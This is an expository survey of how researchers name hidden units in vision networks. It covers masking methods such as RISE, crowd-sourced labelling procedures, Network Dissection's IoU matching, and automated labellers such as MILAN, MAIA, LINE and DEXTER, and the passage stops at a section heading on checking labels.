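Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many parts of an image at once. They draw a 7 by 7 grid and switch each cell on or off at random with equal probability. They enlarge the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and crop the resulting mask at a random offset so the cells fall in a different place each time. They then darken the image wherever the mask is off and record the network's output. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

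The importance of a pixel p is

S(p) = [sum over all masks of f(masked image) × M(p)] / [N × average of M(p)]

Here f is the network's output, M(p) is the mask's value at pixel p, from 0 for hidden to 1 for visible, and N is the number of masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes S(p), when the masks contain only zeros and ones, as the average output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible.

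Petsiuk and colleagues designed the method for class probabilities, but it needs only one number per masked image, so a researcher can use a hidden unit's maximum response instead.

Suppose a unit responds with 8 whenever the left half of an image is visible and with 0 otherwise. Four equally likely masks show both halves, only the left, only the right, or neither, so the responses are 8, 8, 0 and 0. Each half's importance is the average response over the masks that show it, which is 8 for the left half and 4 for the right, even though the right half has no effect on the unit. The values in such a heatmap are therefore informative only relative to each other, and someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn the heatmap into a mask.

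Each random mask covers several places, so some masks will hide both of the dog's eyes. This may help explain why RISE did better than a single sliding square in the researchers' insertion test. The test starts with a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of importance, and measures how quickly the probability of the class rises. On ResNet-50, the average area under the curve was 0.727 for RISE and 0.662 for a sliding square 64 pixels wide. The test used class probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden units. RISE also requires thousands of runs per image, and its heatmaps can be noisy, especially when the objects in an image differ in size.

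### Where a unit fires and what drives it

A thresholded activation map shows where in a photograph a unit fires. Occlusion and random masks show which pixels affect the unit's response, and these can be in a different part of the photograph.

Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that responds to patches of grass only when animals are nearby. A mask that kept the positions with high responses and blacked out the rest of the photograph would show the grass but hide the animals, so "grass" would look like a complete label. Covering the animals before running the photograph through the network should lower the response, which would show that the unit depends on them.

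Masks can also make a label look more certain than it is. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ask how one could tell whether a unit recognises planes in general or only planes in the sky. A thresholded mask might show only the plane, but the program draws this mask after the network has processed the whole photograph, including the sky. To find out whether the sky matters, the researcher has to hide it before the network processes the photograph.

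Zeiler and Fergus found a unit whose top nine image patches seemed to have little in common. They traced each response back to the pixels by running the network's operations approximately in reverse. This showed that the unit responded to grass in the background rather than the objects in the foreground.

The gap between the two kinds of evidence can be wider in vision transformers, where every image patch can exchange information with every other patch within a single layer. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features that a second network had extracted from a vision transformer's responses. One feature, which they named "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, but they traced the response mainly to spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

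A visual inspection of the first 100 features in each layer showed that about 14% of those in layer 22 fired in places that did not match their causes. In insertion tests that measured the feature's response instead of a class probability, patches chosen by tracing restored the response faster than patches chosen because the feature fired there.

That 14% figure does not apply to convolutional networks. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that convolutional layers gather information from gradually widening neighbourhoods, so the place where a unit fires is usually a better guide to the cause. But the theoretical receptive fields in the last layers of a deep convolutional network can cover the whole image, so a high response in one place does not prove that the cause is there.

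### Strong responses and weaker ones

Keeping only a few images can miss a second kind of object that a unit responds to. Suppose 90% of the images that strongly excite a unit show dogs and 10% show cupcakes, mixed at random in the ranking. The chance of seeing no cupcakes is about 39% in the top nine images, 21% in the top fifteen and 0.2% in the top sixty. But if cupcakes always excite the unit slightly less than dogs do, even the top sixty may contain only dogs.

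Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images with the highest mean response. They switched off each unit of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error, changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of a unit's total effect, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

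These figures may exaggerate what a label misses. The total adds up the size of every change, including tiny changes on thousands of images to which the unit barely responds. The top 15 images also had nearly nine times the average effect per image. But a unit's weaker responses can correspond to a different concept from its strong ones. One unit in the network's last stage had high activations for snow and skiing and lower activations for dog-like animals.

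Oikarinen and Weng's earlier labelling program, *CLIP-Dissect*, had a similar problem. Its 2022 paper reports that the labels fitted images from the top 0.1% quite well but were only slightly related to images from the top 1% and 5%. The dataset is partly responsible, because it has a limited number of images for each concept. Even if a unit is a perfect beagle detector, the images ranked after the last beagle have to show something else.

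La Rosa and colleagues divide a unit's responses into several ranges, from weak to strong, and label each range separately. They found that lowering the threshold made some categories of label more common and others rarer. The threshold can therefore affect what kind of thing a unit seems to detect, as well as how much of each photograph is visible.

### Black, blurred or cropped

Blacking out the surroundings focuses the person or program writing the label on the region, but a scrap of brown fur may be hard to recognise without the animal around it. Darkening or blurring the surroundings keeps some context, which may then end up in the label. Hernandez and colleagues give an example from a vision transformer, where a person described one unit's regions as "the crowd" but their program wrote "Athletes", which described the context instead. A rectangular crop has a similar weakness because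 it includes corners where the unit did not respond. It also removes clues about where the region was in the scene.

The choice matters in a different way when the masked image goes back through the network, because the network also responds to whatever replaces the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label the image a balloon if the visible region is oval and the rest is a constant colour. Blurring avoids the sharp outline, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. The researchers therefore started from a blurred image when they added pixels, and replaced pixels with a constant value when they removed them.

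A hidden unit that detects edges could respond to the border of a black mask, which would make the visible region look more important than it is. If the response stays high both when the surroundings are blacked out and when they are blurred, the mask is less likely to be the cause.

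## How do people name a unit from real-image regions?

Researchers often pay people online to look at a unit's masked regions and describe what the regions show. Many use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The procedures differ in how many images people see, who the people are, and whether they can answer that the images have nothing in common.

### Sixty images and three tasks

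Zhou, Khosla and colleagues gave each worker three tasks. The worker first looked at the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, each showing only the region that activated the unit, and wrote a word or phrase for their common theme, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". The worker then marked the images that did not fit the theme. Finally, the worker put the theme in one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces (such as road or grass), object parts, objects, or scenes.

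The researchers chose people without special knowledge and gave them no word list, because a list might have biased the labels or hidden an unexpected theme. They also included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers had to mark all three as wrong before submitting the task, so they couldn't approve every image without looking.

A unit's precision was the share of images that the worker kept. For example, if the worker wrote "lamp" and rejected 12 of 60 images, the precision was 80%. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%.

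*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, which shares several authors with the earlier study, adds that three people independently wrote a phrase for each unit and rated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence if the three disagreed. In a separate round, they asked raters whether each chosen phrase was a valid description.

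### From colours to objects

These ratings show how the labels change with depth in the network trained on scenes. The table starts with the layer nearest the image. Its last three columns count only units with valid labels and leave out the smaller groups of materials, parts and scenes.

| Layer | Units | Valid labels | Colours | Textures | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 |
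| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 |

Colours account for 63% of the valid labels in the first layer and 6% in the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%.

Zhou and colleagues saw the same shift in both networks they labelled, but the network trained on objects had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts, with parts most common around conv4. The network trained on scenes had more units for whole objects and scenes, even though it was trained without object labels.

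In the last layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. In the object network, whose training photographs include many animals, 15 units detected dogs.

In the scene network, the number of units for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a collection of annotated scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue. Training therefore seems to produce detectors mainly for objects that help tell scenes apart. The stronger correlation also supports the labels as a group, because it would be unlikely if the workers had mostly invented their themes.

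### Sixty thousand descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues collected a much larger set of human labels, called MILANNOTATIONS, to train their labelling program. It covers 20,272 units from seven networks. Three people described each unit, giving about 60,000 descriptions.

Mechanical Turk workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 95% to take part. They also had to pass a short test, in which they chose the best description for each of two units from VGG-16, a network that is not in the dataset.

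Each worker saw a unit's top 15 images with the regions that excited the unit highlighted. The researchers describe the task as saying what the regions have in common, but they actually told workers to summarise everything in the highlighted regions in one sentence. They also told workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. A worker could therefore list two themes, whereas workers in the earlier procedure were asked for one.

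Workers had up to an hour for each unit but took about 30 seconds, and earned 8 cents. At that rate, the whole dataset took about 500 hours of work and cost about $4,900 in wages. Workers spent about two seconds per image, including the time to write the sentence. That is probably enough to recognise a row of dog faces, but a hurried worker could easily miss two cupcakes among them. Zhou and colleagues made this less likely by asking workers to decide which images did not fit.

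The table shows how many units came from each network and how well the descriptions agreed:

| Network | Training images | Units | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | objects | 1,152 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | scenes | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | objects | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 | scenes | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | objects | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | scenes | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO | objects | 1,200 | 0.23 |

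AlexNet and ResNet-152 are convolutional classifiers and supply 51% of the units. BigGAN is also convolutional, but it generates images. DINO is the only vision transformer, and its units come from fully connected layers rather than convolutional channels. Agreement for DINO was within the range of the other networks, so there is no sign that people found its units especially hard to describe.

Agreement here is an average BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words in two sentences by meaning. Identical sentences score 1, so values between 0.17 and 0.27 are low. A low score can mean that people saw different things, or that they described the same thing in different words or detail. For example, one person might write "dogs" and another "the faces of brown animals", and both could be right. The descriptions average only four or five words, so a single different word can change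 the score a lot. The researchers attribute some of the variation between networks to how clear the images were.

The wording of the descriptions supports the earlier finding about depth. In the AlexNet trained on objects, adjectives fall from 24% of the words for the first layer to 10% for the last, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. In the BigGAN trained on objects, adjectives rise from 8% in the first layer to 23% in the last. This fits the same pattern because a generator's last layer is nearest the image.

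### Free text, fixed answers and votes

Free text can capture themes that nobody thought to put on a list, and the descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS use 4,597 different words. But free-text descriptions are hard to count or combine. To count the units that detected each object, Zhou and colleagues had to match the workers' phrases by hand to the object names in another dataset.

Fixed answers avoid this problem, but they record less detail. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), workers saw the five images that most activated a hidden feature of a classifier, heatmaps of the important pixels, images altered to activate the feature more, and examples of the class that the feature helped the network recognise. They then chose whether the feature's focus was the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of 1,160 pairs of feature and class, and in 160 pairs the majority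 placed the focus outside the main object. These answers help find features that rely on misleading clues, but the label "background" does not distinguish a feature that responds to grass from one that responds to water.

Fixed answers also let other workers outvote a careless one. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often Mechanical Turk workers make mistakes. They chose five ResNet-50 units with unambiguous labels such as "lizard", and nine workers judged whether the labelled concept appeared in each image. About 13% of individual answers were wrong.

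If those errors were independent, a majority of three workers would be wrong in 4.6% of cases, and a majority of five in 1.8%. The real gain is probably smaller, because several people are likely to misjudge the same difficult image.

Three free-text descriptions offer less protection, because they may all differ. For each unit in the scene network, the label was the phrase from the most confident worker, who may still be wrong. Hernandez and colleagues kept all three descriptions, which preserves the disagreement but does not give the unit one agreed label.

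### When a worker has to find a theme

Neither of the two large labelling efforts gave workers "no common theme" as an option. Workers could have typed it, but people asked to name a theme will usually keep looking until they find one.

This happens more easily when there are fewer images. Suppose a unit's top images are as varied as a random selection, and a worker considers ten unrelated themes, such as "outdoors" or "something round", that each fit half of all photographs. With ten images, the chance that at least one theme fits seven or more by coincidence is about 85%. The chance that at least one fits 12 or more of 15 images is about 16%, and the chance that at least one fits 46 or more of 60 (just over 75%) is well below 0.1%.

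Even with many images, a worker can still broaden the theme. Suppose that 24 of a unit's top 60 images show dogs, 15 show cats, 9 show teddy bears and 12 show unrelated things. The label "dog" has a precision of 40%, "animal" has 65%, and "furry things" has 80%. Only "furry things" passes the 75% threshold. It may be the right label if the unit responds to fur, but the worker may have chosen it simply because it covered more images.

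The planted negatives rule out only the broadest themes. If none of the three planted images contains fur, the worker can mark them all as wrong and still write "furry things".

Precision can also be too high because the same person names the theme and judges the fit. The worker who wrote "animal" knows what the word was meant to cover and may accept the teddy bears, which raises its precision from 65% to 80%. Someone who saw only the word might reject them. (Neither judge learns anything about images outside the top 60, which precision ignores.)

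The later ratings of the scene network's labels separated naming from judging. Raters accepted 64% of the labels across the five layers as valid, close to the roughly 60% of units that passed when workers judged their own themes, so self-judging may not have inflated the pass rate much. The comparison is rough because the raters judged whether a phrase was valid, while the workers' pass rate depended on how many images fitted it.

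In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues also report a second check of the labels that earlier raters had accepted. Raters saw 15 images for each unit and decided whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions. On average, 91% of the votes for conv5 were positive, but only 76% for conv2. Careless answers probably explain some of the negative votes, since workers who are wrong 13% of the time would reject many correct labels. The researchers suggest that people also agree more readily on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures that lower layers detect. But the breakdown in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives this only limited support, since in conv2 about 80% of the votes were positive for colour labels and for texture labels, compared with 68% for object labels.

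Workers who can list several things don't have to fit everything under one theme. In MILANNOTATIONS, one worker described a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". From this list, a reader might suspect that the unit responds to colour or that it has no single theme. A label such as "colourful things" would have hidden this uncertainty.

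### Allowing the answer "none"

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, allowed people to say that a unit had no consistent concept. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to detect objects. For each unit, they took the ten images of one kind of object, such as cars, that activated it most, and darkened each image except where the activation map was high. An annotator then decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images.

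Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". With a "yes", they indicated whether the concept was a part of the object, the background or something else, and typed a name for it. The researchers repeated the procedure for 16 kinds of object, which produced 4,096 questions, and two experts divided them.

On average, 78% of the units had no consistent concept for a given kind of object. Another 7% responded to a part, such as a wheel, 3% to the background, and 10% to something else, most often a colour or texture. By the calculation above, someone determined to find a theme could have found one in most sets of ten images. The experts usually found none, which suggests that people invent fewer themes when they can answer "no". Their expertise may also have made them stricter than crowd workers.

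The 78% can include units that have a consistent theme on other kinds of object. A unit that reliably detects dog ears, for example, would count as a "no" for cars if it responded to nothing in particular on them. The figure was much lower for units that mattered to the network's answer. For each kind of object, about nine units clearly affected the network's score when the researchers switched them off. Only 18% of those had no consistent concept, and 40% responded to a part.

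To check their consistency, each expert also labelled one kind of object from the other's share, and they gave the same answer to 79% of these questions. Most answers were "no", so two people who chose at random, but used each answer as often as the experts did overall, would still agree about 62% of the time.

Asking about one kind of object at a time can also reveal units that respond to a mix of parts. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. If wheels activated it more than legs or paws did, its top images overall might have shown only wheels. Because the experts could type any name, they also identified 29 parts that were missing from the researchers' dataset of annotated parts, including bicycle spokes and car grilles.

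Medical researchers have asked a similar first question. In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-152 to classify mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. They selected the 60 units that most often strongly influenced its output. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at dozens of top patches for each unit, and could see the whole mammogram by pointing at a patch. The researchers first asked them whether the images showed recognisable phenomena, and only then asked for a description.

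At least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units. That count may be generous, because one expert's opinion was enough. The other 15 had no such label, although the researchers had chosen them for their influence. One label was "edge of mass with circumscribed margins", which a crowd worker would be very unlikely to write, so the names people give depend on what they know as well as what they see.

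In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), three experts examined units from four networks. Many units seemed to detect a single known sign of cancer. Others had no clear connection with the disease, and some responded to a mixture of masses and calcium deposits. The experts also co-wrote the paper, so they may have been more inclined than outsiders to see medical meaning.

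A "no" answer can mean different things in different studies. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) asked volunteers whether a unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. Practice examples taught them to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A unit that reliably detects stripes would therefore get a "no", although most people would say its images have a theme.

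Some recent studies of vision transformers also let people say they are unsure. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named the concept behind five top images for each of two features, and could answer "I don't know". They also scored regions in ten further images per feature. The session took 25 minutes on average, so repeating this procedure for thousands of units would take a lot of people's time.

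*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has separate categories for polysemantic features and "uninterpretable" ones, in which nobody can identify anything in common. If both kinds shared a single "none" answer, a unit that responds to dogs and cupcakes would look the same as a unit that nobody understands, although the first needs only a second label.

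## How do programs name a unit, and which images do they use?

Labelling every unit of a large network by hand takes too long, so researchers have written programs to do it. Some programs pick a label from a fixed list, and others write their own phrases. Depending on the program, the images are masked regions of photographs, whole pictures, or pictures the program generates itself.

### Matching units to annotated photographs

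Network Dissection needs photographs whose contents are already labelled. Bau and colleagues combined several collections of these into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most concepts have masks marking the exact pixels that show them, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

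The program runs all these images through the network and keeps only the parts of each activation map above the unit's cut-off, which 0.5% of its responses exceed. This gives the unit a mask for every image. The program then compares the unit's masks with each concept's masks, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks, added up over all images) / (pixels in at least one of the masks, added up over all images)

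Suppose the unit's mask covers 400 pixels of a photograph, a lamp covers 600, and the two share 250. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 250 = 750 pixels, so the IoU is 250/750, or 0.33. Suppose the unit also fires on 250 pixels of a second photograph, which shows a sofa but no lamp. The shared area stays at 250 and the combined area rises to 1,000, so the IoU over both photographs is 0.25.

Network Dissection labels a unit with the concept that has the highest intersection over union (IoU), as long as that IoU exceeds 0.04. The IoU falls when the unit fires on something else or misses part of the concept. The method works from masked regions of real photographs, but it uses the whole dataset instead of a few top images.

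### Why the cut-off is so low

An IoU of 0.04 is a small overlap, but two features of the method keep scores low even for good units. The activation map is too coarse to follow an object's outline, and the unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the dataset's area no matter how common the concept is. If a concept covers 10% of the area, a unit that fires on nothing else can reach an IoU of only about 0.5/10, or 0.05. If sky covers 20%, the limit is about 0.025, which is below 0.04, so even a perfect sky detector gets no label. These limits are approximate because the program skips images that have no labels of the same type as the concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes some bus and airplane detectors as especially good, but gives their IoU only as above 0.25.

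Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore adequate for comparing networks, one of their main aims, but it can give an individual unit a poor label. If the 400-pixel mask and the 600-pixel lamp shared only 39 pixels, the IoU would be 39/961, or 0.041, and the unit would count as a lamp detector even though more than 90% of its mask lay outside the lamp. A 400-pixel mask entirely inside 9,800 pixels of sky would also score 0.041, but every pixel of that mask would fit the label. A score just above the cut-off can therefore mean either that the label is mostly wrong or that it is correct but the unit covers only part of the concept.

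A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but the program reports only the best one, so the label for a polysemantic unit leaves out its other meanings. A unit that detects something missing from Broden's fixed list of concepts will get a low score or a misleading label. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, fired on jets and white ellipsoids, which are hard to describe with a list of everyday objects.

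### Mixing the units at random

If the cut-off were loose enough, almost any combination of responses would match some concept, and a label would carry little information about the unit. Some earlier research had suggested that individual units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They replaced the units with 256 random mixtures by applying a rotation, which mixes responses without losing information.

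Suppose one unit responds with 5 to dogs and 0 to cars, and a second does the reverse. Rotating them can produce two new units, one that adds the original responses and one that subtracts the second from the first, with both results divided by √2. The first new unit responds with about 3.5 to both dogs and cars, so neither word describes it. The second responds with about 3.5 to dogs and −3.5 to cars. Anyone who has both new responses can still calculate the original ones.

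After the rotation, the layer's units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The researchers also found the drop when they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The rotated responses were still just as useful to the network. When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated responses and 51.9% with the original ones.

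Individual units match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do, which is good evidence that they are worth labelling. But the mixtures matched about a fifth as many concepts as the units did, so an arbitrary combination of responses can also reach an IoU above 0.04. The test also showed that labels based only on top images can mislead. The top images for one random mixture consistently showed heads, but its IoU for heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

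Another result supports the labels as a group. A network that learned to colour greyscale photographs, and so never received colour as input, had almost no units with colour labels. A retraining experiment suggests, however, that some labels name an object when the unit responds to one of the object's properties. The researchers retrained an object classifier on scenes and examined 117 units whose labels changed. The old and new concepts had similar shapes for 47 units, similar textures for 31 and similar colours for 18, but were similar types of object for only 13. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. It may have responded to white, streaky textures all along, although the retraining also changed the unit itself.

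### How the labels compare with human ones

Bau and colleagues mixed the program's labels with the human labels for a scene network and had crowd workers vote on them. The workers did not know whether a person or the program had chosen each label.

In the last convolutional layer, 71% of the votes on the program's labels were positive, compared with 91% for human labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few suitable names for simple patterns. The comparison favours the human labels because an earlier group of raters had already accepted the human label for every unit included.

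The gap also depends on the kind of unit. In the last layer, the program did slightly better than people on scene units, with 86% positive votes against 81%, and much worse on texture units, with 39% against 96%. There were only about 20 units of each kind, so these percentages are rough.

Some labels differ because they describe the same regions at different levels. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels can fit photographs of streets, but only the human label predicts that a window blind will excite the unit.

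### Composing a phrase

MILAN, the labelling program from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, avoids a fixed list by composing its own phrases. It reads masked regions from the unit's top 15 photographs. It then looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information with that set of regions, E:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary unit. Hernandez and colleagues trained one network to estimate p(d | E) from the images and human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS, and another to estimate p(d) from the descriptions alone.

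The second term favours specific phrases, because they are rarer. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of describing a set of regions as "animals" and a 15% chance of describing it as "dog faces". An ordinary captioning program would choose "animals". But if people use "animals" for 5% of all units and "dog faces" for 0.5%, then these regions make "animals" 4 times as likely as usual and "dog faces" 30 times as likely. The scores are log 4 = 1.4 and log 30 = 3.4, so "dog faces" scores higher.

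The full formula produces awkward phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by 0.2 and compares only 50 candidates that already have a high p(d | E). With this weaker penalty, MILAN chooses a phrase over one ten times more common only if the rarer phrase is at least 63% as likely to describe the regions. "Dog faces" is 75% as likely as "animals", so MILAN still chooses "dog faces".

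To test MILAN, the researchers trained it on the human descriptions for all but one network and compared its labels for that network with the human ones. On the AlexNet trained on objects, MILAN had a BERTScore of 0.38 and Network Dissection had 0.24. Without its second term, which favours specific phrases, MILAN scored 0.34, so the term helped a little. The term made almost no difference on the ResNet-152 trained on scenes, where MILAN scored 0.31 with it and 0.30 without it.

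MILAN's lead over Network Dissection probably comes partly from style, because MILAN learned to write phrases like those of the crowd workers, while Network Dissection gives only the name of a concept. A third program, which combines concepts into logical formulas, scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the four networks tested. Its formulas may have been less accurate, but they are also written very differently from the workers' phrases. Hernandez and colleagues treat these scores as a basic check on MILAN, not as proof that its labels are useful.

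MILAN's descriptions can be fluent but misleading. It described a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". For a unit that people described as "sea life", it wrote "similar color patterns", which is too vague to predict much. Masking an image also doesn't guarantee that the label describes the right part of it, as the "Athletes" label for a crowd showed.

### Agents that run experiments

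Network Dissection and MILAN use only a fixed set of images. A researcher who suspected that a unit responded only to grass and animals together would also test it on images of grass without animals. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a program that can run this kind of experiment. MAIA gives a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, a set of tools for studying another network.

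*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label the features of vision models. The labelling model writes short pieces of code that can fetch the real images that activate a unit most strongly, generate images from text, edit existing images, and measure how strongly the unit responds and where. It runs one to three prompts or edits at a time, revises its hypothesis, and writes a description when it is confident. After 25 rounds, the program instructs it to conclude.

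For the grass unit, such an agent could generate a meadow with cows, edit the cows out, and compare the unit's responses to the two images. The test is imperfect because the editing program may also change the grass.

MAIA uses both real and synthetic images. Unlike the images from activation maximisation, its synthetic images start from the agent's own guesses in words, so it may never test for cows if none of those guesses mentions them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA with an agent that can also use masked evidence, because one of its tools describes the highlighted regions of an image.

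Running experiments costs more than writing a caption. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA cost about $65 to label 100 units of ResNet-50 with GPT-4o, or about 65 cents per unit. Wages for the three human descriptions of each unit in MILANNOTATIONS came to 24 cents. About ten of the 100 units got no description in the first run and needed another run. The smaller open models that the researchers tried often wrote code that didn't run or lost track of the images.

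### Searching with generated images

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop than MAIA. It first measures a unit's response to 50 real, unmasked photographs from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. It then puts the names of the five classes with the highest responses on a scoreboard, along with five random class names. After that, it uses only whole synthetic images.

In each round, a language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" score well, for example, it might propose "red fruit". An image generator makes five pictures of the concept from different angles and in different lighting, and the concept's score is the unit's average response to them. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the top three, and the program scores that too. The program then labels the unit with the highest-scoring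 concept.

One unit started with the label "pool table", but LINE found that it responded more strongly to "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

The scoring rule favours the concept that excites the unit most, which can be narrower than the full range of things the unit responds to. For example, LINE will choose "weightlifting", with an average response of 6, over "physical exercise", with 5, even if the unit responds to every kind of exercise. The scoreboard can help here because it keeps the scores of the other concepts, and it can also reveal a second, unrelated meaning. A picture of weightlifting also usually includes a gym, and without a mask the score doesn't show which of the two the unit's response depends on. LINE outscored three earlier programs on a benchmark, but that benchmark tests labels on generated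 images, which LINE also uses to choose them.

*DEXTER* also searches for words that lead to pictures that strongly activate a unit, but it uses gradients, as activation maximisation does. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the sentence, and the picture goes through the network under study. The program then computes the gradient back through all these steps and uses it to change the language model's input so that its next words produce a stronger response. Because the gradient is very weak by the time it reaches the language model, the program also records which words have worked best on average and steers the search towards them.

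Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues tested their program, DEXTER, on class outputs by generating 100 images for each of 30 classes. On average, about 75 of the 100 images activated the intended class, compared with 65 when the prompt was just the class name. Without the record of successful words, the average fell to 12.

DEXTER uses only synthetic images. To write its report on a class, it has a vision-language model caption 50 images one by one, and a second copy of the model summarises the captions. If no caption mentions a pattern, the summary is unlikely to include it. DEXTER can also describe hidden units. For the class "dog sled" in a ResNet-50, it described the five most active units in the layer before the output, and none of the descriptions included a sled. This agrees with *Salient ImageNet*, where crowd workers had judged that all five units depended on something other than the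 main object.

In one study, 100 crowd workers compared images from DEXTER and from an earlier method, whose prompts don't have to be ordinary words, with heatmaps of what the units responded to in real photographs. The workers more often saw a match in objects and context with DEXTER, and in shape, texture and colour with the earlier method. This fits the objection that information about a unit is lost when it has to be put into words.

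### Reading images with heatmaps

The simplest recent approach is to show a general-purpose model the images that activate a unit most and ask what they have in common. Researchers still use this approach for convolutional units. For example, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses vision-language models to name the channels of two ResNets and tests whether adding contrasting examples to the prompt improves the labels.

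Some programs give a language model only text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which studies features extracted from a vision transformer, the language model receives captions of image patches and a score from 0 to 10 for each patch's activation. One caption describes blue sky, white clouds and a peaceful atmosphere. If the feature responded to a particular shade of blue or to the edge of a cloud, the language model would be unlikely to identify that from the caption.

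Other programs add heatmaps, which show where the unit fires without hiding the rest of the picture. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, showed GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for individual neurons in vision transformers. GPT-5.4 saw each image on its own, as a heatmap and with the heatmap laid over it. It had to decide whether one visual feature explained all the responses and, if so, describe it. The images were whole pictures that a diffusion model generated from ImageNet class names, and they were not designed to excite any particular neuron.

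To check the judgements, the researchers gave the model ten new images without heatmaps and asked which would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test was fairly easy, because five images ranked just below the top 20 and the other five came from the bottom half of the ranking. The result shows that the model learned something real about the neurons, but not that it could tell a dog detector from a fur detector.

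Dravid and colleagues did not measure how much the heatmaps helped. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, compared descriptions made with and without heatmaps. They studied features extracted from models that answer questions about images. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to five top samples, each an image with its text, and had it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". In one version of the test, they also gave it heatmaps.

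GPT-4o-mini then sorted further samples by whether they matched the description. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Adding heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2, a large gain, although the researchers call these early results.

Better descriptions may explain only part of the higher score. In the version with heatmaps, the model also saw heatmaps when it sorted the new samples, which may have helped it find the relevant part of each image. A fairer test would add heatmaps only when the model writes the description.

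The heatmaps also came from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and showed where the heads that contributed most to the feature attended. A convolutional unit has no attention heads, but its own activation map can serve as a heatmap. The gain may therefore differ for convolutional units.

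## How is a unit's label checked?

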